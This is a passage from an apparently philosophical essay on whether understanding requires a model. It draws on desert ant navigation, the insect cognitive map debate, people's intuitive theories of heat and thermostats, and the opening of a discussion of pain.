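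Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, produced a similar mistake without carrying ants to the nest entrance. They made ants repeat a familiar homeward route, marked by landmarks, after the ants had already reached the nest. The ants followed the landmarks but also added each repetition to their running total. An ant that has walked a 10-metre route home twice has a total that puts it 10 metres beyond the nest, so the ants ran away from home. Andel and Wehner conclude that the ants had no "cartographic information" about the nest and the feeder, such as that the nest is always south of the feeder.

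Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, found a good reason for this seemingly stupid behaviour. Every nest of this species gives off a plume of carbon dioxide, which ants follow to the entrance, and colonies attack strangers. An ant that followed the first plume it met on the way home could easily die in another colony's nest. Spehr and colleagues released ants half a metre downwind of their own nest. Over 90 per cent of those with 10 metres of their home vector left to run ignored the plume, whereas 97 per cent of those that had completed it went straight in. Keeping ants in the sun for two hours first, which killed fourteen of them, did not make the survivors significantly more willing to enter.

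Searching ants behaved differently. An ant that has run the full length of its home vector without finding the nest builds up a new total as it searches, which keeps its loops centred on where the nest should be. Even when this new total had also reached 10 metres, 70 per cent of the ants followed the plume from their own nest. When Spehr and colleagues put searching ants beside a foreign nest, a third went in, and the residents attacked them at once. So the effect of the same distance from home depends on whether the ant is homing or searching. Spehr and colleagues could not tell whether ants keep two totals or use one total differently in the two situations.

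### What makes the total about home?

A representation has to be capable of being wrong, and these ants provide some of the clearest examples of error in an animal. The ants at the entrance all made the same mistake, and anyone who knew where the feeder was could have predicted its length and direction. Without an internal guide, they would have followed the smell into the nest or wandered at random. The best explanation is that something in each ant represented the nest's location incorrectly. The arms of Watt's governor can be wrong too, but they respond to an engine beside them, while a home vector usually represents a place the ant can't detect.

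Looking like something isn't enough to represent it. In *Brains in a vat*, Putnam imagines another ant, which crawls over sand and leaves a line that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people, on reflection, would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill. It has never seen him or a picture of him, and it didn't intend to depict anyone. Putnam concludes that the line does not in itself represent anything. Similarly, Simon's friend couldn't tell from the shape of the sketch whether it showed the path of an ant, a skier or a boat.

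On Putnam's view, the line in the sand lacks the right sort of causal link to Churchill, who had no part in producing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states the principle that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them.

The home vector, by contrast, represents the way home even though the activity of a few nerve cells presumably looks nothing like a salt pan with a hole in it. It does so because every stride the ant took from the nest helped produce that activity, and the activity steers the ant back. Being caused by the journey wouldn't be enough on its own. The ant's footprints are also effects of the journey, and they record the route in far more detail than the home vector does, but they don't represent the way home for the ant because it doesn't use them to get there.

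This matters for the definition of a world-model as a structure that "mirrors" the world. If mirroring only meant resemblance, the caricature would be a model of Churchill's face. The home vector mirrors the world only in that it changes with the ant's position, and it captures just one relation, between the ant and its nest. Researchers have long disputed whether ants also have something that relates other places to each other.

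### The map dispute

In 1948 the American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way with a cognitive map, a single representation of how the places in a terrain relate to one another, whatever route the animal has travelled. His best-known evidence was that some rats took a shortcut. He and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths, one of which led almost directly to where the food had been. Of 53 rats, 19 chose that path. Ever since, many researchers have treated a new shortcut between familiar places as the sign of a cognitive map.

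The result has been hard to replicate. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 13 published studies that used mazes of this kind, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. More often they preferred paths next to the one they had learned, or showed no preference.

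There is other evidence for maps in mammals. A rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, contains "place cells", each of which is active when the rat is in a particular spot. *The Map's Design* (Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone, 2025) describes how, when a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, its place cells may briefly fire in the pattern for somewhere else, such as a far corner. An animal needs at least this much to try out a route in its head before taking it, so this is some evidence of a model in the strong sense.

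The dispute over whether insects have cognitive maps has lasted decades. In *The cognitive map debate in insects*, Dhein (2023) finds that the two sides largely agree about what a map would be. Supporters of maps hold that an insect combines what it has learned into one map-like representation, which it can consult when deciding where to go. Opponents hold that the information stays in separate processes, each with its own task, and that the insect combines only their outputs to choose a direction. The leading figures on the two sides, Randolf Menzel and Rüdiger Wehner, trained under the same mentor, and in 1990 they wrote together that neither ants nor honeybees have a cognitive map. Menzel, who works on honeybees, later changed his mind, but Wehner, who works on desert ants, did not.

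### A shortcut without a map

In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) built a simulated insect to find out how much it could do without such a map. The insect stores a separate vector from the nest to each feeder it has visited. It also continuously updates a vector from the nest to its present position. To visit a feeder, it subtracts its position vector from the feeder's stored vector and moves in the direction of the difference. When the difference reaches zero, it has arrived.

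Other parts of the program store landmarks, each with a direction to take when the simulated insect reaches it. These memories do not exchange information. A set of "motivation units" determines which memories can affect movement, depending on whether the insect is going out or coming home and which feeder it is looking for.

Suppose the simulated insect has learned the way to feeders A and B on separate trips from the nest, and has never gone from one to the other. It goes to A and finds no food. The motivation for A falls, the motivation for B takes over, and the program subtracts its running total from the stored vector for B. Because the insect is at A, its running total equals the vector for A, so the result is B − A, the direct route from A to B. The program cannot subtract one stored vector from another, and it has no record of how A and B are related.

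The simulation proves that shortcuts don't require a map, but it can't show that real ants find them this way, or even that they take them at all.

### Two feeders in a salt pan

Voegeli and colleagues ran the missing experiment, which they describe as the first demonstration of this ability in any insect. They trained desert ants to visit two feeders at the ends of separate channels. Feeder A was 4.5 metres from the nest and feeder B 5.7 metres, in directions 45 degrees apart. The channels let the ants see a strip of sky, which they need for their compass, but hid the landscape. Each ant made four trips to A, four to B and two more to A. For the next trip, the researchers removed both feeders and opened a channel that ran left and right from where A had been.

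The distance between the feeders follows from the law of cosines:

AB² = 4.5² + 5.7² − 2 × 4.5 × 5.7 × cos 45° ≈ 16.5, so AB ≈ 4.1 metres.

Ants in the new channel ran back and forth, and the researchers recorded where each one first turned round. Of 60 ants, 40 first turned on the side where B had been. The result was similar whether B had been on the left (21 of 31 ants) or on the right (19 of 29). If the ants had chosen sides at random, 40 or more would have turned on B's side in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. Among 17 ants that had learned only about A, 8 first turned on the left and 9 on the right.

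A third of the trained ants began on the wrong side, so this is only a tendency. But the places where the ants concentrated their search provide further evidence. A narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. Voegeli and colleagues calculated from earlier work that the feeders would seem to the ants to be between 2.3 and 5.7 metres apart. The ants' searches peaked closer to these mistaken positions than to the true one at 4.1 metres. As with the stilts, an error in what the ants measured led to a corresponding error in where they went.

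Voegeli and colleagues interpret the result in terms of vectors because the ants had never walked between the feeders and could see no landmarks. They had only two vectors, each starting from the nest, and a running total. If we draw A straight ahead of the nest, B is 4.03 metres ahead and 4.03 metres to one side. An ant at A has a running total of 4.5 metres ahead. To match the vector for B, it must go 4.03 metres sideways and 0.47 metres back, which is again 4.1 metres in a straight line. It can do this without representing the distance or direction from A to B.

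A rival explanation is that the ants subtracted one stored vector from the other. That would be closer to a map, since it would let them work out how two places are related without being at either. According to Voegeli and colleagues, some researchers think bumblebees calculate with stored vectors in this way. Voegeli and colleagues prefer the simpler account for the ants because an ant keeps updating its total until it is back inside the nest, so the total was available throughout the test. That makes the simpler account more likely, but the results fit both.

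Cruse and Wehner had already proposed an experiment that would distinguish between the two possibilities. Researchers would catch an ant as it leaves the nest, when its total is still zero, and put it down at an empty feeder A that it can recognise from landmarks. If the ant can combine what it knows about the two places, it will set off towards B. If it works like the simulation, it will follow the whole nest-to-B vector from A and, with the distances in the Tunisian experiment, finish 4.5 metres beyond B. Nobody has yet done this under well-controlled conditions. Voegeli and colleagues mention unpublished preliminary tests in which *Cataglyphis fortis* ants did not take the direct route.

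An observer who could read an ant's two stored vectors could calculate the 4.1 metres between the feeders, as we did. In the weak sense, then, the ant contains a model of the feeders' relative positions. If Cruse and Wehner are right, it does not have one in the strong sense, because it can use this information only after walking to one of the feeders.

Experiments with landmarks also count against a map. Some Australian desert ants that live among bushes and grass learn one route to their food and a different one back. *Ant Navigation* (2006) reports that when researchers moved homebound ants onto their own outbound routes, the ants behaved as though they were lost, although they had passed those places many times. A map that showed where those places were should have worked in either direction. According to *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* (2026),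 ants dragging heavy food backwards along a familiar route also fail to recognise the scene, apparently because they are facing the other way and can't rotate it in their minds.

### The case for maps in honeybees

The best evidence for maps in insects comes from honeybees. In 2005 Menzel and colleagues used radar to follow bees that knew the area around their hive. They trained the bees to fly to a feeder, caught them there and released them somewhere else. In the version Cruse and Wehner describe, the feeder is east of the hive and the release point is north of the feeder. The bees first flew west, following their home vectors, found no hive and searched in widening loops. Eventually most of them stopped searching and flew straight home, while others flew to the feeder first and then home. Menzel and colleagues concluded that the bees had recognised where they were on a map and worked out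 a course, and that they could choose between two destinations.

Cruse and Wehner reply that a bee need only have learned which way to fly from each of various landmarks. Their program does this and gets home in much the same way once its search happens to bring it to a landmark it knows. The bees that went to the feeder first are harder to account for. Cruse and Wehner suppose that the outward and homeward states were both active in these bees and steered them alternately, but admit that they can't say why the outward state was active at all. The map explains these bees more naturally.

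In 2014 James Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues tested the reply more directly by using an anaesthetic to disrupt bees' internal clocks. Bees need the time of day to tell direction from the sun, so any directions they had stored relative to the sun should have misled them. Once the bees discovered that their first flight had taken them to the wrong place, they still got home as quickly and accurately as other bees. Voegeli and colleagues cite this paper along with an answer from thirteen critics, whose title says there is "still no convincing evidence" of cognitive maps in honeybees. The critics mainly argued that if the landscape contains enough information to tell a bee where it is, it may also contain enough to guide the bee home without a map. That objection seems fair. The experiment counts against the explanation that bees rely on landmarks tied to a sun compass, but insects might also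 steer by comparing what they see with remembered views.

Recent robotics research shows that the simpler methods work outside simulation. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (2026) describes robots that learn to judge from what they see how far away home is and in which direction, using estimates from path integration as training data. Because path integration is imperfect, their routes home are winding, and a preliminary look at recorded honeybee flights found a similar pattern. More specific experiments are needed to test whether bees learn this way.

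Honeybees may have maps and desert ants may not, but Dhein warns against inferring this from the existing literature, because it comes from two groups of researchers with different aims, methods and favourite animals. For example, the philosophers Alexis Knoll and Georges Rey tentatively concluded that honeybees have representations in a full sense and that desert ants lack them, but their sources on bees were supporters of maps and their sources on ants were opponents.

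Dhein makes a similar criticism of Michael Rescorla's argument about insect representations. Ruth Millikan had suggested that insects use only "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe a situation and direct an action at once. Rescorla objected that honeybees keep information and motivation separate, but he was drawing on the research that favours maps. Cruse and Wehner's program doesn't separate the two so cleanly, because a stored vector has no effect unless the matching motivation is active. This is fairly consistent with the behaviour of the ants that ignored their nest's plume while homing but followed it while searching.

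### Does a desert ant understand where it is?

A model-based account could credit the desert ant with understanding one thing, the location of its nest. On Freeborn's definition, for instance, the running total is a model that is accurate enough for the ant's purposes. It works on routes the ant has never taken, so it is not a memorised list. The compass and the strides connect it to the ground, and the ant derives a heading from it. The stilts are a difficulty because lengthening an ant's legs doesn't move its nest, and a good model should not be sensitive to things that make no difference. But Freeborn requires the connections to hold only in the normal course of things, and an ant's legs don't normally change length partway through a trip.

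Dellsén's account would credit the ant with much less understanding, because it requires a grasp of how things depend on one another. Walking changes both an ant's position and its total, so the two normally agree, but carrying the ant changes only its position. An ant that then runs 8 metres from its own nest entrance is like somebody who pushes down a barometer's needle and expects a storm. The ant relies on a connection that usually holds, but shows no sign of grasping why it holds or when it would fail. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) finds no convincing evidence that any insect builds models of cause and effect.

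On an ability-based account, whether an ant understands where it is depends on what it can do. It can get home from new places after new journeys, return to a feeder days later and head for a second feeder when the first is empty. This is much more flexible than Stokhof's watch, which prompts its owner to stand up whatever the circumstances. But knowing where you are would normally include noticing that you have arrived, and the displaced ants failed to do that. Their failure counts directly against their understanding on this account, however well the running total explains it.

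How much this mistake counts against the ants depends on which circumstances matter. Ants are not ordinarily carried from a feeder to their nest, and in ordinary life, ignoring the smell of a nest that is in the wrong place keeps an ant alive. People also make systematic mistakes in situations that experimenters have designed to mislead them, and we don't usually conclude that they understand nothing about the subject. A more serious failing is that the ants could not correct the mistake. A ship's navigator who has estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading will discard the estimate if the home harbour unexpectedly comes into view. The ants kept to their estimate even at the nest, and most still did after five minutes among their nestmates.

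The errors are therefore evidence both for a representation and of how little the ant understands. A regular mistake shows which rule is being followed, as when Wittgenstein's pupil wrote 1004 after 1000, and the ant's rule is to run until the total reaches zero. The ant does not refute the thesis that a good enough model is sufficient for understanding, because although it does not understand the terrain, it also seems to have no model of it. It does have a model of the way home, which is arguably the one thing about its position that it understands.

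## Do people understand heat by means of a model?

A metal ruler feels colder than a wooden one from the same pencil case. Most people conclude that it is colder, although both rulers have been in the room for hours and are at the same temperature. Like the ants that ran away from their own nest, they are relying on something that usually works but misleads them here. Unlike the ants, they can check with a thermometer and learn why the feeling misled them. Whether they need a model of heat to do so depends partly on what is in people's heads when they think about heat, which psychologists disagree about.

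### What the hand feels

Receptors in the skin respond to the skin's own temperature and to changes in it. When a hand touches an object, the two surfaces settle at a shared temperature,

T = (e₁T₁ + e₂T₂)/(e₁ + e₂),

where T₁ is the starting temperature of the skin, T₂ that of the object, and e₁ and e₂ measure how readily each material exchanges heat. As Jain (2022) notes, e is the only property of the materials that matters here. It is the square root of the material's conductivity multiplied by the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of it by one degree. The material with the larger e pulls the shared temperature closer to its own.

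Suppose the skin is at 33 °C. Ho (2017), in *Material recognition based on thermal cues*, gives e as about 1,170 for skin and 24,000 for aluminium, in standard units, and Marín (2007), in *Teaching thermal physics by touching*, gives 380 for hard wood. If both objects are at 20 °C, then

- for aluminium, T = (1,170 × 33 + 24,000 × 20)/(1,170 + 24,000) ≈ 20.6 °C;
- for wood, T = (1,170 × 33 + 380 × 20)/(1,170 + 380) ≈ 29.8 °C.

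By the same formula, wood would have to be about −18 °C to cool the skin as much as aluminium does at 20 °C. The table shows what happens at other temperatures.

| Temperature of both objects | Skin touching aluminium | Skin touching wood |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 20.6 °C | 29.8 °C |
| 33 °C | 33 °C | 33 °C |
| 60 °C | 58.7 °C | 39.6 °C |

The formula is only a first approximation, because real surfaces touch at scattered points and blood keeps warming the skin. Still, it correctly predicts that copper at room temperature cools the skin more than plastic does. Jones (2009) reports in *Thermal touch* that ten seconds of contact with copper cools the skin by up to 5 °C, while plastic cools it by less than 2 °C. The formula also correctly predicts that metal feels hotter than wood when both are hotter than the skin. Nave gives the example of steel and wood at 100 °C in *Steel and Wood at Zero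 Celsius*.

The feeling is a fairly good guide to what is happening to the skin, and people use it to tell metal from plastic in the dark. They make an error when they treat it as a measure of the object's temperature.

The table also provides a test of what somebody understands. A person who thinks that metal is cold by nature will predict that it always feels colder than wood. Someone who knows that metal exchanges heat with the hand faster can work out that the difference will disappear at skin temperature and reverse above it. The usual scientific explanation is also slightly inaccurate. In Yeo and Zadnik's (2001) multiple-choice test about heat, the best answer to the ruler question is that metal conducts energy away from the hand more rapidly. Marín (2006), in *Thermal Physics Concepts*, objects that this suggests only conductivity matters, whereas e also depends on how much heat it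 takes to warm the material. A student who gives the test's answer will still get most questions about rulers right.

### Hot sweaters and valves

Psychologists use the term "intuitive theory" for a fairly coherent set of untaught beliefs about how part of the world works. People certainly have untaught beliefs about heat. *Heat, Energy and Temperature Concepts of Adolescents, Adults and Experts* (Lewis and Linn, 1994) lists several common ones, including that metals attract or absorb cold and that wool warms things. *From Thermosensation to the Concept of Temperature* (Ezquerra and Ezquerra-Romano, 2021) adds that many people think of cold as the opposite of heat, although cold does not correspond to any quantity in physics.

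These beliefs lead to predictions, and people don't give them up easily. *Conceptual change and wooly hats* (Glessmer, 2015) retells the story of a primary school class who wrongly thought that sweaters and hats were hot, so they put thermometers inside them and expected the readings to rise. When the readings stayed the same, the children spent days improving the experiment so that nothing would distort the result.

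The best-known study of such beliefs in adults is Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986). Kempton interviewed people in depth about heating their homes and found two theories of how a thermostat works. The feedback theory, which is correct for nearly all American homes, is that the thermostat turns the furnace on when the house is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough, while the furnace runs at a single rate. The valve theory is that the thermostat works like the knob on a gas cooker, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. Kempton estimates that between 25 and 50 per cent of Americans hold the valve theory.

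Suppose a house is at 60°F and its owner wants it at 70. According to the valve theory, a setting of 85 will get it there sooner than a setting of 70. In fact both settings take equally long, but at 85 the furnace keeps running after the house has reached 70.

In *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, Kempton compares what people in Michigan said about their heating with what instruments recorded in their houses. A couple Kempton calls Bill and Renee kept the thermostat at 62°F when they were out and at 70 or 72°F when they were home. Bill's explanation was close to the feedback theory. Jonelle shared another house with her mother, three grandchildren and various visitors, and the setting there ranged from 50 to 86°F in one week, with no daily pattern. Jonelle turned it up "to get the house hot" and then turned it down again, which she compared to preheating an oven with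 a higher flame.

Jonelle's method took more attention than Bill's, but it worked. Somebody was nearly always home to adjust the thermostat, and the temperature stayed roughly between 70 and 80. Kempton found no evidence that the method wasted energy. The following year, a new head of household left the thermostat at one slightly higher setting all day, and the house used more energy, according to a rough calculation that allowed for the weather.

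The valve theory is often useful because many of its predictions are true. Higher settings do make a house warmer and use more fuel. Even turning the thermostat up too far can make sense. Walls, furniture and clothes warm up more slowly than air, so people may still feel cold when the air has reached the temperature they want, and making the air hotter for a while compensates for this. People who hold the valve theory would then be doing the right thing for the wrong reason, since the furnace isn't working any faster. Someone who holds the feedback theory can also turn the thermostat up, but they have to know about the walls and clothes to see why it helps.

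As Kempton says, two households can't prove that the theories caused the behaviour. People also may not hold just one theory each. When Kempton asked Jonelle what makes the furnace come on, she described the feedback mechanism quite clearly. Bill, who was nearly right about the thermostat, thought that a house loses heat in proportion to the volume of its heated rooms, not its outer surface. So did everyone else who gave a clear answer. This mistake rarely matters, because few American houses have a large room without outside walls.

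In *Two theories of home heat control*, a later version of the thermostat study, Kempton (1987) defends the word "theory" because these ideas apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. That makes the valve theory a model in the strong sense, since Jonelle can use it to work out what would happen at 85. It also closely resembles the working models that Craik thought people reason with, except that it works differently from the thing it models.

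### Before heat and temperature came apart

Scientists once had mistaken ideas about heat too, and we can use their writings to examine more closely how such ideas fit together. Physicists now distinguish heat from temperature. A bath and a cup of water may both be at 40 °C, but warming the bath to that temperature takes far more heat. If we pour two such cups together, the amounts of heat used to warm them add up, but the temperature stays at 40 °C. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, remarked in passing that physicists had not made this distinction before Joseph Black did in the eighteenth century.

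Carey (2022), in *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist*, describes asking Kuhn how anyone could think with a concept that didn't distinguish heat from temperature. Kuhn didn't know, but he suggested a book of experiments by a seventeenth-century academy in Florence, whose members called themselves the Experimenters. Marianne Wiser, who had trained in physics, led the study, which she and Carey published in 1983.

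The book's experiments on heat and cold were about how substances expand, freeze, melt or boil, and it gave thermometer readings as "degrees of heat" or "degrees of cold". Wiser and Carey at first assumed that these were the temperatures of the substances, but then the tables made no sense. When reading the book for about the thirtieth time, Wiser noticed that the thermometer was not in the substance. The Experimenters thought of heat and cold as two different things that a source, such as a fire or some ice, gives to whatever is near it, and they were measuring the strength of the source. They often judged this by how fast the thermometer's reading changed. Some of their thermometers had 100 degrees and others 400, and none used a fixed point such as the freezing point of water. They therefore had no measure of temperature, let alone of heat. They used a single notion of strength for some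 of the purposes that those two concepts now serve.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) wrote to Carey to ask how the Experimenters had managed to stay confused, since everyone knows that a little cold water hardly cools a lot of hot water. If we add one litre at 20 °C to nine litres at 80 °C, the mixture will be at (1 × 20 + 9 × 80)/10 = 74 °C. To work this out, we need to know both how much water there is and how hot it is, and a single notion of strength does not separate the two. Perhaps the Experimenters could manage without the distinction because they were mostly asking what a given source would do to a given substance. McCarthy thought that all concepts outside mathematics are confused to some extent, and that the interesting question is how far one can get with them.

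Carey concludes that we can't translate the Experimenters' terms into ours one at a time and have to reconstruct the theory that gave them their meaning. One assumption made sense of so many puzzling tables that there is good evidence of a theory to reconstruct. But the theory in the book may not be exactly what any one member of the academy believed, since two members had Aristotelian views of heat and cold while others wanted to explain them mechanically. Some philosophers also think scientific concepts are more stable than Carey does. Norsen (2010) argues in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* that the concept of temperature has kept its meaning through two radical changes in the theories around it.

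### One theory or many pieces?

Carey thinks children's ideas resemble the Experimenters'. She, Wiser and Carol Smith found that young children have a single concept that combines weight and density, much as the Experimenters had one that combined heat and temperature. On this view, children have a coherent theory that differs from the scientific one, and learning science means replacing it. The psychologist Stella Vosniadou thinks children's theories differ from scientists' in more ways, but agrees that children's ideas are coherent and few in number.

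Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks that people's untaught understanding of physics consists of hundreds or thousands of small pieces, each of which comes to mind only in some situations. One is that more effort produces a greater result. People apply it to pushing a box, persuading a friend and much else. They don't derive it from anything deeper, and it need not agree with the other pieces.

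In 2002, Christos Ioannides and Vosniadou asked 105 children and teenagers, from kindergarten to high school, 27 questions about forces on objects such as stones. Nearly 90 per cent of them seemed to use a single meaning of "force" throughout, and the whole group used only a few such meanings. This supported Vosniadou's side, because if people's ideas came in loose pieces, their answers should have varied much more from question to question.

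diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, put this to the test by repeating the study as closely as they could, with many of the same questions and the same range of ages. They did not find the same consistency. They then asked about further situations, and found that people changed their answers in response to features that Ioannides and Vosniadou had not considered. Some preschoolers even thought that the colour of a block made a difference. The answers were not random, but no short list of meanings could account for them. In 2011 Douglas Clark and colleagues applied both teams' methods of scoring to answers from five countries, and diSessa (2017), in *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, reports that the results agreed with the second study and not the first.

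diSessa and colleagues also describe an experiment by Michael Ranney, who asked people to predict the path of a pendulum bob that comes loose in mid-swing and of a trapeze artist who lets go. Only 20 per cent predicted the same path for both. Even among those who said that the two situations were fundamentally similar, only 31 per cent did.

All of these experiments were about motion, but people's ideas about heat seem to vary in the same way. *Family Conversations About Heat and Temperature* (Luce and Callanan, 2020) gives examples from Clark's interviews with eighth-graders. Some said at one point that metal and glass objects in an oven would be at the same temperature, and at another that the metal would be hotter because it is a good conductor. One thought wood and metal would reach the same temperature in the hot trunk of a car but not in an oven. Others thought metal must be a good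 insulator, because people wrap cans of soda in foil to keep them cold. Yeo and Zadnik found that students generally don't notice such contradictions.

Defenders of intuitive theories can reply that these students are moving from one coherent theory to another and using parts of both. As Luce and Callanan point out, each side can explain most of the other's evidence. The defenders' reply would be stronger if they could predict which students are in transition and which answers those students will mix. Without such predictions, inconsistent answers do not count against their view, even though consistent answers count in its favor. On present evidence, diSessa seems closer to the truth, at least about force.

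But this does not settle the matter for heat, or for the Experimenters, who studied heat and cold much more systematically than schoolchildren do. diSessa and colleagues also argue that "coherent" and "fragmented" need better definitions. Someone with a few loosely related ideas may be less coherent than someone with many closely related ones. And a concept that lacks one of our distinctions is not necessarily confused, since physicists ignore many distinctions that seem obvious to everyone else.

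### A law made from intuitions

Even if untaught ideas are loose pieces, people might be able to build a model out of them. diSessa's *The Construction of Causal Schemes* describes a school class that did. The teachers asked what happens to a glass of cold milk on a kitchen table. The students all knew that it would warm to room temperature, but not how or why. They drew graphs, and then recorded the temperature of hot or cold water in a test tube standing in a larger amount of water at room temperature. The curves were steep at first and then levelled off.

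Before the teachers had explained anything, a student whom diSessa calls W suggested that liquids like to be in equilibrium. W said that a liquid far from equilibrium will "freak out" and work harder to get there, then calm down as it gets closer. diSessa traces this explanation to two familiar ideas. The first is that things out of balance return to balance, slowing down as they approach it, which describes the temperature curve but doesn't explain it. The second is that more effort produces a greater result. W combined them by treating the temperature difference as the cause of the effort and the rate of warming or cooling as its result.

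As the class used the idea, the students gradually stopped talking about freaking out. They were left with the rule that a greater difference in temperature means a faster change, which is essentially Newton's law of cooling:

dT/dt = −k(T − Tₛ),

where T is the temperature of the liquid, Tₛ that of its surroundings, t the time and k a constant that depends on the liquid and its container. In a room at 20 °C, tea at 80 °C is 60 degrees too warm, so it cools twice as fast as it will when it reaches 50 °C. All the students came to agree with the rule, and most of them used it without help to explain other cases of heating and cooling. Another student, R, had arrived at nearly the same idea independently during the experiment.

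diSessa argues that this could not have happened if intuitive ideas were a rival theory that students had to give up first. W's idea about effort causes trouble in mechanics, where students often take it to mean that a steady push produces a steady speed, although it actually produces a steady acceleration. Applied to cooling, the same idea led to the right law. As diSessa accepts, a single class can show only that such learning is possible, and the other classes suggest that it is uncommon. One of them built an equally stable model that was wrong.

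At the beginning of the lesson, the students could say that the milk would warm up, and some could draw the right curve. By the end, they had a rule for predicting what would happen to a hotter liquid or in a colder room. They plausibly understood cooling better, and they had gained a small model in the strong sense. But they could not have built it without the pieces, so it would be odd to say that someone with only the pieces understands nothing.

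### Must understanding be true?

diSessa writes that "true and false simply do not apply" to the pieces, which merely work in some situations and not in others. If so, a piece is not by itself a representation, because a representation can be wrong. That seems right of "more effort gets more of a result" in the abstract. But once somebody applies it to a particular case it leads to a claim, and the claim that tea cools faster when it is hotter is true. The students who expected metal to be hotter than glass in the oven were making a false one.

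Many philosophers think that understanding has to be mostly true. Jonathan Kvanvig allows some false beliefs at the edges of a person's understanding but not at its centre. The way people talk about their own mistakes supports this. If Jonelle found out how her furnace worked, she would probably say that she had only thought she understood the thermostat. Without some requirement of truth, an astrologer with an elaborate and consistent system would count as understanding why people fall in love.

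Catherine Elgin, on the other side, points out that scientists often understand things by means of ideas that are false, and sometimes they know it. *Age of Invention Counting Caloric* describes how some pioneers of thermodynamics believed that heat was a subtle fluid called caloric. One of them, Sadi Carnot, argued in 1824 that a steam engine gets its power from caloric falling from a hot place to a cold one, much as a mill gets its power from falling water. He concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. There is no such fluid, and an engine uses up some of the heat it takes in, but his conclusion was correct. Carnot seems to have understood engines better than someone who had never thought about them.

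Teachers rely on simplified pictures too. Haglund, Jeppsson and Schönborn (2015) recommend telling children that heat flows from warmer objects to colder ones, as a step towards a molecular account, because it may help them distinguish heat from temperature.

Those who side with Kvanvig can answer that Carnot understood the true part of his theory, namely how the work depends on the temperatures, and that the fluid was only a means of reaching it. But Carnot could not have separated the two in 1824, and he reasoned about the temperatures by thinking about the fluid. So a false model can at least be a means of understanding, even if what one understands through it has to be true.

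The valve theory can be judged in the same way. It correctly relates the setting to the warmth of the house and to the fuel bill, but it is wrong about how fast the furnace runs. On Dellsén's account, where understanding grows with the accuracy and scope of one's model, Jonelle understands her heating in part, and Bill understands it better. An ability-based account leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. Jonelle can keep a crowded house comfortable, but she would give the wrong answer if asked how long the house would take to reach 75 with the thermostat at 85. On either account, a model that one can run provides much understanding only if it is also right about the things one is trying to understand.

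It is less clear whether loose pieces are a counterexample to the thesis that understanding requires a model. The eighth-graders understood some things about hot metal, and many of them probably had no single model of heat. But a piece that relates effort to results can act as a very small model when someone applies it. If a collection of these pieces counts as a model, they are not a counterexample, but the thesis then puts little constraint on how a model's parts fit together. If a model has to be one consistent structure, the thesis implies that people who contradict themselves about ovens and car trunks don't understand heat at all, even when they correctly explain why their tea is getting cold.

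## Does understanding pain take a model, the experience, or neither?

Pain is a harder test than heat for the idea that understanding something means having a model of it. A metal ruler can feel colder than a wooden one when a thermometer shows they are the same temperature, but no instrument can show someone with a burnt hand that it doesn't really hurt.

"Knowing that fire hurts" can also mean several things. A baby that touches a candle flame and snatches its hand away has withdrawn from damage and probably felt pain. Understanding what pain is differs from both, and an adult shows it by warning the baby, guessing how badly the burn hurts and knowing what would soothe it. A model might be necessary for any one of these three and not for the others.

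### Pulling away

When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat and send signals up the arm. *Walking a fine line* (Newton, 2013) describes how such signals enter the spinal cord at the dorsal horn. Cells in the cord then excite the nerves that bend the arm and inhibit the nerves that would straighten it. Other fibres carry signals to the brain, but the hand has usually begun to move before the person feels anything. An animal whose spinal cord no longer connects to its brain will still pull its foot away from a pinch.

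This withdrawal reflex needs no model of fire. It responds in much the same way to a flame, a hot pan and a pin, and it can't stop a hand from touching a flame in the first place. Like Watt's governor, it has one fixed job. Someone who traced its wiring could work out which movements take a hand away from harm, so the reflex may contain a model of the arm in the weak sense. But no one could use the reflex to work out what a candle would do.

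The physiologist Charles Sherrington coined the term nociception for the detection of stimuli that can injure tissue. Ramirez, Habib and colleagues distinguish nociception from pain, an unpleasant experience that can occur without any such stimulus. Their paper, *Null Mutation in SCN9A in which noxious stimuli can be detected*, describes a patient who could detect harmful stimuli but felt no pain.

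People can also pull away from a painful stimulus without being distressed by it. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) describes people who had lobotomies as a last resort for chronic pain. They reported that the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them, yet they still flinched, often more than other people do. Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage, also say that they are in pain and don't mind it, but they hardly pull away at all. Six such patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. So a person can feel a sensation they call pain without knowing, in any practical sense, to avoid fire.

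### Does the feeling depend on a model?

Gerrans thinks that ordinary pain depends on a model of the self. To protect the body, the brain has to coordinate very different responses, from releasing its own painkillers to calling a doctor. According to Gerrans, it does this by attributing signals from many sources to a single lasting self, which it represents as both their origin and the thing to be looked after. In asymbolia, the brain registers damage but fails to attribute it to the patient's own body, so the damage doesn't seem to matter. Pain in a missing limb is the opposite failure, because the model still includes a limb that is gone.

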